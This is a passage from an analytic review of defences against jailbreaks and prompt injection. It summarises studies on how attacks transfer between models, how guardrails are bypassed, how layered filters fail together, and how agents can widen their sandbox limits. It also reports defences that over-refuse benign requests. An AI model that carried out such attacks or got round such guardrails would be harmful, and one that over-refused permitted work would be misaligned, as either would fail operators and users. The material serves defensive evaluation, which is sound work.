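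Attacks designed for images can also make a defence for other kinds of data look stronger than it is. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, retested defences for Android malware detectors that describe each app by 10,000 features, each either present (1) or absent (0). An attack designed for images produces values in between, such as 0.7 for a permission that an app either requests or doesn't. The tester has to round these values to 0 or 1, which can undo the attack. A better rounding method raised one well-known attack's success rate against the PAD-SMA defence from 8% to 37%.

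PAD-SMA combines a malware detector with a second model that looks for adversarial examples, and uses adversarial training for both. In earlier tests, each of 15 attacks succeeded against it less than 17% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed an attack for features that can only be 0 or 1, and it succeeded 95% of the time. The new design accounts for only part of the increase, because a version of PGD reached 80% in the same tests. The researchers allowed 10,000 steps in these tests, tuned the settings for each defence and used the better rounding method.

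When the attacker ignored PAD-SMA's second model, the new attack succeeded only 3% of the time. The best defence also depended on how many features the attacker could change. With at most ten changed, the attack succeeded 23% of the time against AT-MaxMA, which uses adversarial training alone, and 36% against PAD-SMA. With no limit, it succeeded 97% of the time against AT-MaxMA and 95% against PAD-SMA.

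These attacks changed lists of app features rather than the apps themselves, so side effects might make them harder to carry out on real apps. The apps also date from 2011 to 2018. But a low attack success rate on malware is weak evidence that a defence works if the testers used an attack from image research without adapting it.

### From one language model to another

Attacks and defences may both work differently after a shop changes the model behind its refund agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5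 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten robust models transferred much better than those that had beaten weak ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% worked on more vulnerable models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a deeper, more widely shared weakness to get past strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a weak model.

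The exact percentages are uncertain because only 44 attacks came from Opus 4.5, each rerun was a single attempt, and attacks didn't always work again even on the model they had first worked on. Contestants could also adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which would make transfer look more common than it is.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern in web-browsing agents. Of the tasks on which an injection hijacked GPT-5, an average of 82.5% also led to a hijacking on another model, compared with 39.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 was the most robust model tested, so transfer from it was measured only on weaker models, while transfer from DeepSeek-R1 was also measured on GPT-5. The contest is better evidence, because nearly every model in it was more vulnerable to attacks that had worked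 on robust models than to attacks that had worked on weak ones.

A company that moves from a robust model to a cheaper, less robust one should therefore expect many known attacks to keep working. If it moves to a more robust model, the old attacks will probably fail, but that is weak evidence of safety. In the reruns, 45% of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but the rate may also be lower because nobody in the contest had practised on it.

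#### Defences tuned on another model

How well a defence in the prompt works can also depend heavily on the model. *AEGIS* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly improved a prompt for detecting injections, using GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then gave the same prompt to three other models. The table shows the share of attacks detected.

| Model | Before tuning | After eight rounds of tuning |
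|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for tuning) | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

The tuned prompt seems to work better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on GPT-4.1-mini, the model used to tune it, but Flash already detected 62% of attacks with the original prompt. Tuning raised the detection rate by 76 percentage points on GPT-4.1-mini, about 35 on each of the two Gemini models, and 14 on GPT-4.1-nano, which is from the same provider as GPT-4.1-mini.

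*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that a paraphrasing defence had very different effects on two small open models, and recommends testing each defence on the model it will protect. The study used only 20 attacks per model, which is too few to support conclusions much beyond this.

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to explain when a defence carries over. They compared 82 models from 24 providers by asking them the same questions. Another program, called an embedding model, turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers got similar lists. The distance between models a and b is

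D(a, b) = √( (1/m) · Σⱼ ‖μₐⱼ − μᵦⱼ‖² )

Here m is the number of questions, and μₐⱼ and μᵦⱼ are the models' average lists for question j. If two models give nearly the same answers to every question, the distance is close to zero. The researchers can calculate it without seeing either model's parameters.

Helm and colleagues tested a defence that places a single example of an attack and a refusal before every prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 such examples and kept the one that worked best, then used it to defend other models. The further apart two models were, the less one model's example helped the other. The correlation between distance and benefit was −0.88 with a judge that looked for refusal phrases and −0.82 with a language model as judge. These correlations are between averages for ten groups of model pairs, so individual pairs fit the pattern less closely.

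With the phrase-based judge, a defence taken from the nearest model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, and one taken from a model by the same provider lowered it by 28.6. Choosing by provider was no better than choosing at random. With the language model as judge, choosing by nearest model lowered the rate by only 0.9 points more than choosing by provider.

The defence may work largely by making models refuse more requests of all kinds. When 11 of the models used the examples chosen for them, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the phrase-based judge. This drop was about as large as the reduction in successful attacks. The study is therefore good evidence that a tendency to refuse carries over between similar models, but weaker evidence that the ability to tell attacks from harmless requests does.

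### A new task, new software or a body

The same model can be more vulnerable in one job than in another. In the contest, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used ordinary software tools and 2.5% of the time against coding agents. But the safest job differed between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable when it operated a computer through its screen (16.2%) than when it used ordinary tools (8.9%).

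The definition of success may also need to change. Dziemian and colleagues usually required an attack to stay hidden, because a user who notices it might be able to respond. At the shop, the money may be gone before anyone reads the agent's final message. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and that figure is more relevant to the shop than the 8.5%.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. They first tested 19 models with the same simple software, planting instructions in the files and outputs that agents met during 40 long computing tasks. When they replayed 456 successful attacks in other agent software, 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. The ranking of the models could also change.

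This result doesn't mean the other software is four or five times as safe, because the attacks weren't adapted to it and some might have failed on a second try in the original software too. An attacker with 102 working attacks also has many options.

Nguyen and colleagues found that filters built to catch harmful chat messages were of limited use against planted instructions. In a set of cases where attacks often worked, 58% succeeded with no defence and 44% with these filters. Warning the model to distrust planted instructions cut the success rate to 14%. The warning's effect on ordinary work varied between models, and an attacker who adapts to it might succeed more often.

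#### When the agent can move things

When a language model controls a robot, a harmful instruction can get past a filter without causing harm, because the robot may fail to carry it out. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two rates from tests in a simulated home. The bypass rate is the share of cases in which the guardrail, a filter or set of checks around the agent, never intervened. The harm rate is the share in which the dangerous outcome occurred. The tests used two language models as the robot's planner and 300 unsafe instructions, such as ones that could start a fire, disguised with five kinds of jailbreak.

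| Guardrail | Bypass, GPT-4o | Harm, GPT-4o | Bypass, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% | – | 42% |
| Llama Guard, reading the instruction | 40% | 20% | 40% | 18% |
| RoboGuard | 82% | 24% | 93% | 24% |
| AgentSpec | 80% | 36% | 80% | 32% |
| MADRA | 22% | 13% | 48% | 25% |
| RoboSafe | 7% | 6% | 23% | 15% |

With GPT-4o, RoboGuard and AgentSpec had almost the same bypass rate, but harm was much less common with RoboGuard, a difference that a buyer who looked only at bypass rates would miss. If the instructions that got through had led to harm as often as instructions did with no guardrail, 48% of the time, both harm rates would have been about 39%. AgentSpec's was close to this, while RoboGuard's was 15 points lower. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to send a rejected plan back for revision. This doesn't fit well with their definition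 of a bypass, in which the guardrail never intervenes, so the reason remains unclear.

The change of planner most affected MADRA, a defence in which several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe. Its bypass rate rose from 22% to 48%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because some attacks adapt to the planner, so the attacks were different. That can't be the whole explanation, because MADRA's bypass rate also rose from 30% to 61% against a fixed template that put the instruction in a fictional setting. Llama Guard's rate against the same template stayed at 38%. The language models that conduct MADRA's debate may be the cause.

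RoboSafe had the lowest harm rate with both planners, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions with GPT-4o and 75% with DeepSeek-V3.2, so it would be of little use to someone who wanted the robot to do housework.

Giving a filter more information doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues gave Llama Guard the robot's camera image as well as its plan, the bypass rate with GPT-4o rose from 44% to 66%. They think an ordinary-looking kitchen may make a dangerous plan seem harmless. If so, a shop that starts to accept photographs of damaged goods should retest its filter, even if the filter's maker advertises support for images.

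### The same defence, months later

A defence can get worse even if its operator changes nothing. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The study assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The decline therefore came from ordinary changes in the jailbreaks people were sharing. Performance could decline much faster if attackers were trying to evade the detector.

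Piet and colleagues mostly solved the problem by retraining the detector every week on new requests, using its own predictions as labels. This lowered the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, without new human labelling. This works only if jailbreaks change gradually. If a completely new kind appears, the detector may label it harmless and then be retrained on that wrong label.

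For such cases, they built a second system that tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. The second system missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%, at a false positive rate of 1%) but caught some new kinds that the retrained detector had missed.

Malware changes quickly too. In the data used to test AdvDA, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families hadn't appeared in the month before. Even with monthly retraining, AdvDA caught only about 70% of the next month's unaltered malware. MalGuise's success rate against AdvDA averaged 13%, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across months, so a test in a single month could have given a very different result.

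Other changes happen all at once, when a provider updates its model or adds a feature to the interface. For example, letting users write the start of a model's answer was enough to weaken a defence against distillation. If the provider announces such a change, an operator can at least test again before accepting it.

### Predicting the result for an untested system

The robustness of the model that an attack first beat was a good predictor of how widely the attack would work. How similarly two models behaved was a fairly good predictor of whether one kind of defence would carry over between them. Attacks on Gmail's classifier likewise transferred better from substitute models that resembled it.

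A model's provider was a less consistent guide. It gave some indication of robustness in the contest, where Claude and GPT models had the lowest attack success rates, but it didn't help Helm and colleagues choose a defence. General ability was also a poor guide. Models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge tended to be slightly more robust in the contest, but the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have been due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation, −0.28, with a different test of knowledge.

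They also found that attacks succeeded more often against models that took more steps to finish ordinary tasks (a correlation of about 0.5), but they found no such relationship within a single model. The shop therefore can't assume that shorter tasks would make its agent safer.

In the most direct attempt at prediction, Helm and colleagues used 50 models with known attack success rates to estimate the rates of 29 others, and repeated this with 200 different divisions of the models. After five attacks on each new model, their best method was wrong by about 11 percentage points on average. With 50 attacks, comparing the new model with others improved the estimate very little over counting how many of the attacks worked.

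An average error of 11 points is acceptable for someone deciding which of 80 models to test first, but far too large for a shop that wants to know whether attackers will succeed 1% or 5% of the time. The method also can't predict results for an untested system, because it needs at least a few answers from the new model.

It also predicts only the result of a fixed set of attacks, which can reveal little about how a defence performs against an attacker who adapts to it. In PAD-SMA, the attack success rate rose from 3% to 95% when the attacker took the whole defence into account. None of these studies predicts a new system's performance against an adaptive attacker.

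The predictions also depend on tests of systems that resemble the new one. Helm and colleagues compared models that answered questions in a chat, without tools, filters or payment limits. One of their tests was closer to the shop's situation. It compared 100 versions of a small Google model that differed only in their standing instructions, and attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%. If instructions alone can make that much difference, a result for the model the shop rents can't replace a result for the shop's agent.

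Results from other deployments are better evidence that an agent is vulnerable than that it is safe. If an attack has beaten a more robust model in a similar role, the shop has good reason to expect that it could beat its own agent. The shop learns much less from attacks that failed against someone else's agent, because its own model, instructions or customers may differ in a way that matters. It would probably learn more by sending 50 varied test emails to its own agent than from any comparison with published results. If none succeeded and the attempts were independent, the true success rate for such emails could still be almost 6%, but that figure would at least apply to the system the shop runs.

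## Costs, side effects and combinations of defences

Even an accurate attack success rate doesn't measure a defence's drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Honest customers wait while staff check emails that a filter wrongly stopped, and every extra model takes time and computing power. The defence that stops the most attacks can rank last once an operator accounts for these drawbacks.

### When most alarms are false

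Suppose that a filter reads 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. That makes 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

tπ / ( tπ + f(1 − π) )

where t is the share of attacks that the filter catches, f is its false positive rate and π is the share of messages that are attacks. When π is tiny, f matters far more than t. Catching every attack would add only five real alarms, while lowering f to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones.

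This can reverse the ranking of two filters. A second filter that catches only 80% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages would raise about 180 alarms per million messages, 80 of them real. If a person needs two minutes to check an alarm, checking the first filter's alarms takes about 336 hours and checking the second's takes six. The second also misses 15 more attacks, so the choice depends on how much harm each missed attack does.

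The first filter might suit the shop much better. If ten of the shop's 1,000 daily emails were fraudulent, about half of the filter's alarms would be real. In a test set with as many attacks as harmless messages, 99% of its alarms would be real. If a vendor reports only the 99% figure, the buyer can tell very little about how reliable the alarms will be in live traffic.

### Nine guardrails and five measures

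*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared nine guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. Several had two versions, usually one that reads the user's prompt and one that also reads the model's answer, so the comparison covered 13 versions. The researchers ran nine jailbreak attacks on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. To measure false positives, they used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless requests that look toxic. They also measured how much delay and memory use the guardrails added.

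The overall ranking is based on an equally weighted average of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The measures were attack success, the share of attacks that got past the guardrail itself, delay, memory and false positives. The table shows some of the results.

| Guardrail | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Overall rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% | – |
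| Prompt Guard, a small classifier | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
| Llama Guard, reading answers | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |
| GuardReasoner, reading answers | 14.1% | 19.2% | 11 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, reading prompts | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |

GuardReasoner, a language model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict, stopped the most attacks when it read prompts, but ranked last overall because it was slow and used a lot of memory. Llama Guard ranked second, although it lowered attack success on Llama 3 by only about one percentage point. By the same scoring, using no guardrail would rank about seventh, because it causes no delay or false positives and takes no memory. If an operator scored only attack success and false positives, with equal weight, the version of GuardReasoner that reads answers would move from eleventh place to first.

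Llama 3's own refusals also contributed to Prompt Guard's first place. About 60% of the attacks got past Prompt Guard with both Llama 3 and Vicuna, but Llama 3 refused most of those and Vicuna refused fewer. The same guardrail would provide much less protection in front of a model that refuses fewer attacks.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt with random changes to the characters and takes a vote on the answers. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded more often on average with SmoothLLM than without it. The increase came entirely from one multi-message attack, which succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% without it. When that attack is excluded, the average success rates are almost equal.

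Checking the answer as well as the prompt reduced false positives. A guardrail called WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the toxic-looking requests when it checked only the prompt, and less than 5% when it checked both. The worst guardrail on these requests, a version of SelfDefend, flagged 22.1%. But a guardrail can't check an answer until the model has generated it. Checking only the prompt can save time, because the model doesn't have to answer a blocked prompt.

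Wang, Ji and colleagues conclude that the best guardrail depends on the deployment's security needs and its limits on time and memory. But an attack that adapts over several messages succeeded at least 90% of the time against every guardrail on Vicuna. The guardrails that run on language models caught only some of 203 prompt injections, the kind of attack that matters most for the refund agent.

### Defences that backfire

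A defence can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. They measured how often the models answered unsafe questions and refused safe ones, their accuracy on mathematics, health, law and following instructions, and the time and energy they used.

They also recommend a defence for each of four types of deployment. The table gives the results for these defences on Mistral 7B, one of the models.

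| Defence | Recommended for | Unsafe questions answered | Ordinary requests refused outright | Mathematics accuracy | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 1× |
| Perplexity filter | General assistants that must be fast and capable | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 1.1× |
| Llama Guard | Consumer products with moderate risk | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 1× |
| SelfDefend | High-stakes compliance | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 1.1× |
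| SmoothLLM | Hostile settings with time and money to spare | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 6.1× |

The perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, is a poor default for general assistants. On all six models tested by Zhang and colleagues, it led to outright refusals of 43–45% of ordinary requests and lowered the share of unsafe questions answered by at most 3.5 percentage points. They still call rule-based filters like this one often the safest default for such assistants, because it adds little overhead and leaves accuracy on tests almost unchanged. Elsewhere they describe it as among the defences most prone to refuse too much, but they don't take this into account in their recommendation.

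In the survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues, a perplexity filter had the fewest false positives of the 13 versions on the toxic-looking requests. They set its threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plain harmful prompts, so it blocked only very strange text. The two studies used different requests, but the threshold probably explains much of the contrast. An operator therefore can't tell from a filter's name how many honest users it will block.

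SelfDefend uses a second language model to look for harmful requests, and it blocks almost every unsafe question. It also made Mistral unusable for normal tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the share of unsafe questions answered from 7.5% to 1.5%, left mathematics accuracy at 81%, and raised outright refusals of ordinary requests only from 1.6% to 4.4%. A compliance department could accept those side effects on Llama, though accuracy on health questions also fell from 53% to 14%.

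Llama Guard rarely caused refusals, which fits the advice for consumer products, but it did little about unsafe questions. It also lowered Mistral's accuracy on health questions from 42% to 14%. This study provides no support for recommending SmoothLLM in hostile settings, because the unsafe questions were not jailbreaks. Wang, Ji and colleagues provide some support for a narrower recommendation. They found that SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of the gradient-based attack GCG on Vicuna from 89% to 14%, but did much less against most of the other attacks.

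### What two layers stop together

Since each defence has gaps, operators often use several, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as stacking safety techniques that are each meant to be sufficient, so that the system stays safe if some fail.

Suppose that two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss an attack 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the pair still misses 10% and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between:

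P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates on the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, or 4.6% when ρ = 0.4.

If the operator stops every message that either filter flags, false alarms add up. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless messages will together flag almost 2% if their errors are independent. In the example of a million messages, a second filter as good as the first would catch nearly all of the remaining five attacks, but would also raise about 10,000 more false alarms. The operator could instead stop only the messages that both filters flag. With independent errors, that would catch about 90 attacks and raise only about 100 false alarms. In practice, a harmless message that one filter flags may well be flagged by the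 other too, which would make false alarms more frequent than this estimate.

#### Whether real layers fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks on the actions an agent proposes to take. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One check was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help.

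A layer can also improve without improving the stack. Yang added patterns for cloud services, which lowered the pattern layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. But any three of the judges would, between them, already have stopped every dangerous action that the new patterns caught.

Readers can easily overlook the need for staff in such figures. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 are counted as caught and 9.8% if they are counted as missed. The shop can use the lower figure only if it has someone to do the reviews.

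No attacker adapted to these checks, and one who knew the patterns could avoid all of them. Even without an attacker, the patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection on subjects they weren't written for. The shop's payment limit doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the refund amount, not on wording. A limit and a language-model filter should therefore fail for different reasons, though the limit doesn't stop small fraudulent refunds.

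Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven layers around Vicuna 7B and tested it with attacks that adapted to the defences. One layer, a guard model, cut attack success from 74% to 3% on its own. Five of the other six made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, still got past the guard model 19% of the time. The full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% estimated from the separate layers.

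### CASCADE: choosing a combination

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked for good combinations of defences at three stages: guards that block prompts, text added to prompts, and guards that block answers. Their four-step search began with 19 attacks and 15 defences.

1. They ran all the attacks on six models without added defences, and kept five attacks that worked well and differed in kind.
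2. They measured how much each defence, alone or with others at the same stage, worsened the models' ordinary answers, and kept those that did the least damage.
3. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.
4. They combined the preferred defences from different stages and measured again.

Their success rate allows each attack the same number of queries as others of its kind:

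ASR@max_q = (1/|D|) · Σ_d max over n, v of I(Q_{d,n,v})

D is the list of forbidden goals, and Q_{d,n,v} is the nth attempt at goal d with variant v of the attack. I is 1 if the judge counts the attempt as a success and 0 otherwise. A goal counts as met if any attempt succeeds. The budget ranges from 5 to 80 queries per goal, depending on the kind of attack. An attack with three variants and a budget of 36 gets 12 attempts with each variant. Plain requests get the same budgets, and with 80 attempts they succeeded on 98% of goals on Vicuna, more than any of the four sophisticated attacks with that budget.

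Luo and Han recommend three combinations.

| Priority | Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in utility | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on prompts; a safety reminder in the prompt; Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on prompts; Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s |
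| Efficiency | Prompt Guard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

The guard models in the security combination have 43.1 billion parameters in total, compared with 7.1 billion for the efficiency combination, so the security combination needs far more memory. Defences can also reduce utility, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. These losses overlap when defences are combined. Prompt Guard alone reduced utility by 0.8% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone by 6.7%, but the two together reduced it by 7.0%.

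The benefit of a second stage depended on the attack. SeqBreak hides the harmful request in a series of harmless ones. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 19% of goals against the prompt guards of the utility combination and on 56% against its answer guards. If the two stages' errors were independent, it would have succeeded on about 11% against both together, but it succeeded on 20%, so the answer guards added nothing. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite and disguise the request, succeeded on 48% of goals against the prompt guards, 11% against the answer guards and 4% against both, about what independence predicts. The comparison with independence is rough because these rates count goals after many attempts, not single inputs.

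#### What the averages hide

The reduction in attack success is an average of the percentage reductions for each attack, so very different defences can have similar averages. Luo and Han retested the combinations on two newer models with 200 goals, most of them new. On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reduction was 92.3% for the utility combination and 90.4% for the efficiency combination. No attack succeeded on more than 1% of goals against the utility combination, but ReNeLLM succeeded on 21.5% against the efficiency combination.

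The scores are close because one attack, DSN, succeeded on only 2% of the 200 goals even without a defence. With the utility combination, it succeeded on one goal, which counts as a 75% reduction for DSN and lowers the average by five points. An operator should therefore look at the highest success rate that remains. With the security combination, that rate was zero on GPT-5.4-mini and 16.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where SeqBreak had succeeded on 99.5% of goals without a defence.

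The retest also measured false positives on 250 harmless but borderline prompts. Without a defence, neither model refused any of them. The security and utility combinations wrongly rejected 7–8%, and the efficiency combination 1.2%. The rates should be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline requests, but nobody measured them there.

#### How far to trust the combinations

Luo and Han chose the five attacks for their success against undefended models and didn't adapt them to the combinations. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target particular defences, but argue that choosing such attacks could look like cherry-picking and that testing every attack against every defence would take too many resources. Both points are fair for the early steps, but Luo and Han could still have tested each of the three final combinations against one capable attacker with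 a fixed budget. Adaptive attacks have weakened twelve published defences, so an operator can't treat 97.4% as the chance that a determined attacker fails.

The combinations also had an advantage in the main test because Luo and Han selected and scored them with the same attacks on the same two models. The retest mostly removes this advantage for models and goals, but not for attacks, because it used the same five. Each attack was a single message, so the results don't cover the longer conversations that got past nearly every guardrail in the survey.

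The study supports using a combination against people who copy published jailbreaks, who may well be the majority of attackers. Against the same attacks, the utility combination achieved a 94.6% reduction, compared with 79.9% for the best single guard, and it reduced utility slightly less. SeqBreak got past the strongest combination on 16.5% of goals without any adaptation, so an attacker who can adapt it should do at least as well with the same budget.

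These results are less useful to the shop, because a guard that detects dangerous content is not designed to block a polite request for an undeserved refund.

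## A procedure for choosing a defence

An operator can choose a defence by ruling out options and testing only those that remain. A published ranking can't replace this process. The steps that take the least work come first, because their results may make later tests unnecessary.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. List the harms and the likely attackers | Judgement, helped by records of past fraud |
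| 2. Look for a measure outside the model that removes the risk | Tests of agents whose software limits their actions, and case studies that rest on judgement |
| 3. Discard defences whose assumptions the deployment breaks | Experiments in which defences failed outside their assumptions |
| 4. Test the rest in place with adaptive attacks | Repeated findings that fixed tests had missed serious weaknesses |
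| 5. Compare the yearly losses | Simple arithmetic, but with guesses about the number of attacks |
| 6. Decide what will trigger another test | Evidence that results go out of date, but little on how soon |

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but apparently no study has compared the losses of companies that follow such a procedure with those of companies that don't.

### Harms and attackers

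Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) has review questions for the first step, written to help security engineers and data scientists, whose skills rarely overlap, discuss threats together. The questions were published before language-model agents were common, but several apply directly to the refund agent. They include what it would take to make the service turn away legitimate users, and how the operator would notice outputs that were wrong but caused no errors. A wrongful refund looks like any other refund in the shop's payment records, so somebody would have to check a sample of refunds against the returns policy.

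The shop might list two kinds of attacker. Opportunists are customers who try a trick they have read about, and each success costs the shop roughly the price of an order. A targeted attacker spends weeks studying this shop, and might get the agent to pay out on a hundred orders or reveal customers' records.

Such lists go out of date. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. By August 2026, practitioners had ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row in the list of ten main risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. For this edition, OWASP (2026) also drew on research into thousands of real incidents, but relatively few of them involved prompt injection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*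 (2026). That could mean that attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice or report them. The ranking is a good reason for the shop to put prompt injection on its list, but it doesn't help estimate how many attacks to expect.

### Measures outside the model

An operator can often make an attack pointless without making the model harder to fool. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most companies should try this first. They estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

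They compare the two models with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

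z < pA

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which would count further against the robust model.

Both assumptions about attacks favour the robust model, which strengthens the argument. The assumption of equal costs does the opposite. If an ordinary error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ, the condition becomes

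z < cₐpA / ( cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp )

The general formula in the paper is missing a factor of z, so this version is derived from the paper's starting equation. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example could give up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy and still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Their advice therefore depends mainly on attacks being rare.

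They support this by rating nine combinations of attack and access for an average company. They consider evasion realistic for attackers with partial or black-box access, poisoning unrealistic, and white-box attacks impractical. They acknowledge that the values behind these ratings come from their own judgement. The rating for white-box attacks wouldn't have applied to Gmail's file-type classifier, because its parameters were public.

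Most of the recommended measures are ordinary security practices. A company can require a credit card before giving access to a model, add hand-written rules, or retrain every few months so that attacks stop working. To guard against poisoning, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later change to either.

Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key, so that access would not depend on the face recognition model. In another case, attackers could fool the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings from its list of harmless software to malware. Raff and colleagues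 considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies there, because anyone could buy the product and extract the list. The cases are useful illustrations, but nobody tested the proposed remedies.

#### When the permitted action is the harmful one

The case for outside measures is weakest for agents. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for the security company Pillar, warns that sandboxes, lists of allowed actions and manual review can fail once an agent carries out the actions. In some attacks, a list of allowed commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its sandbox.

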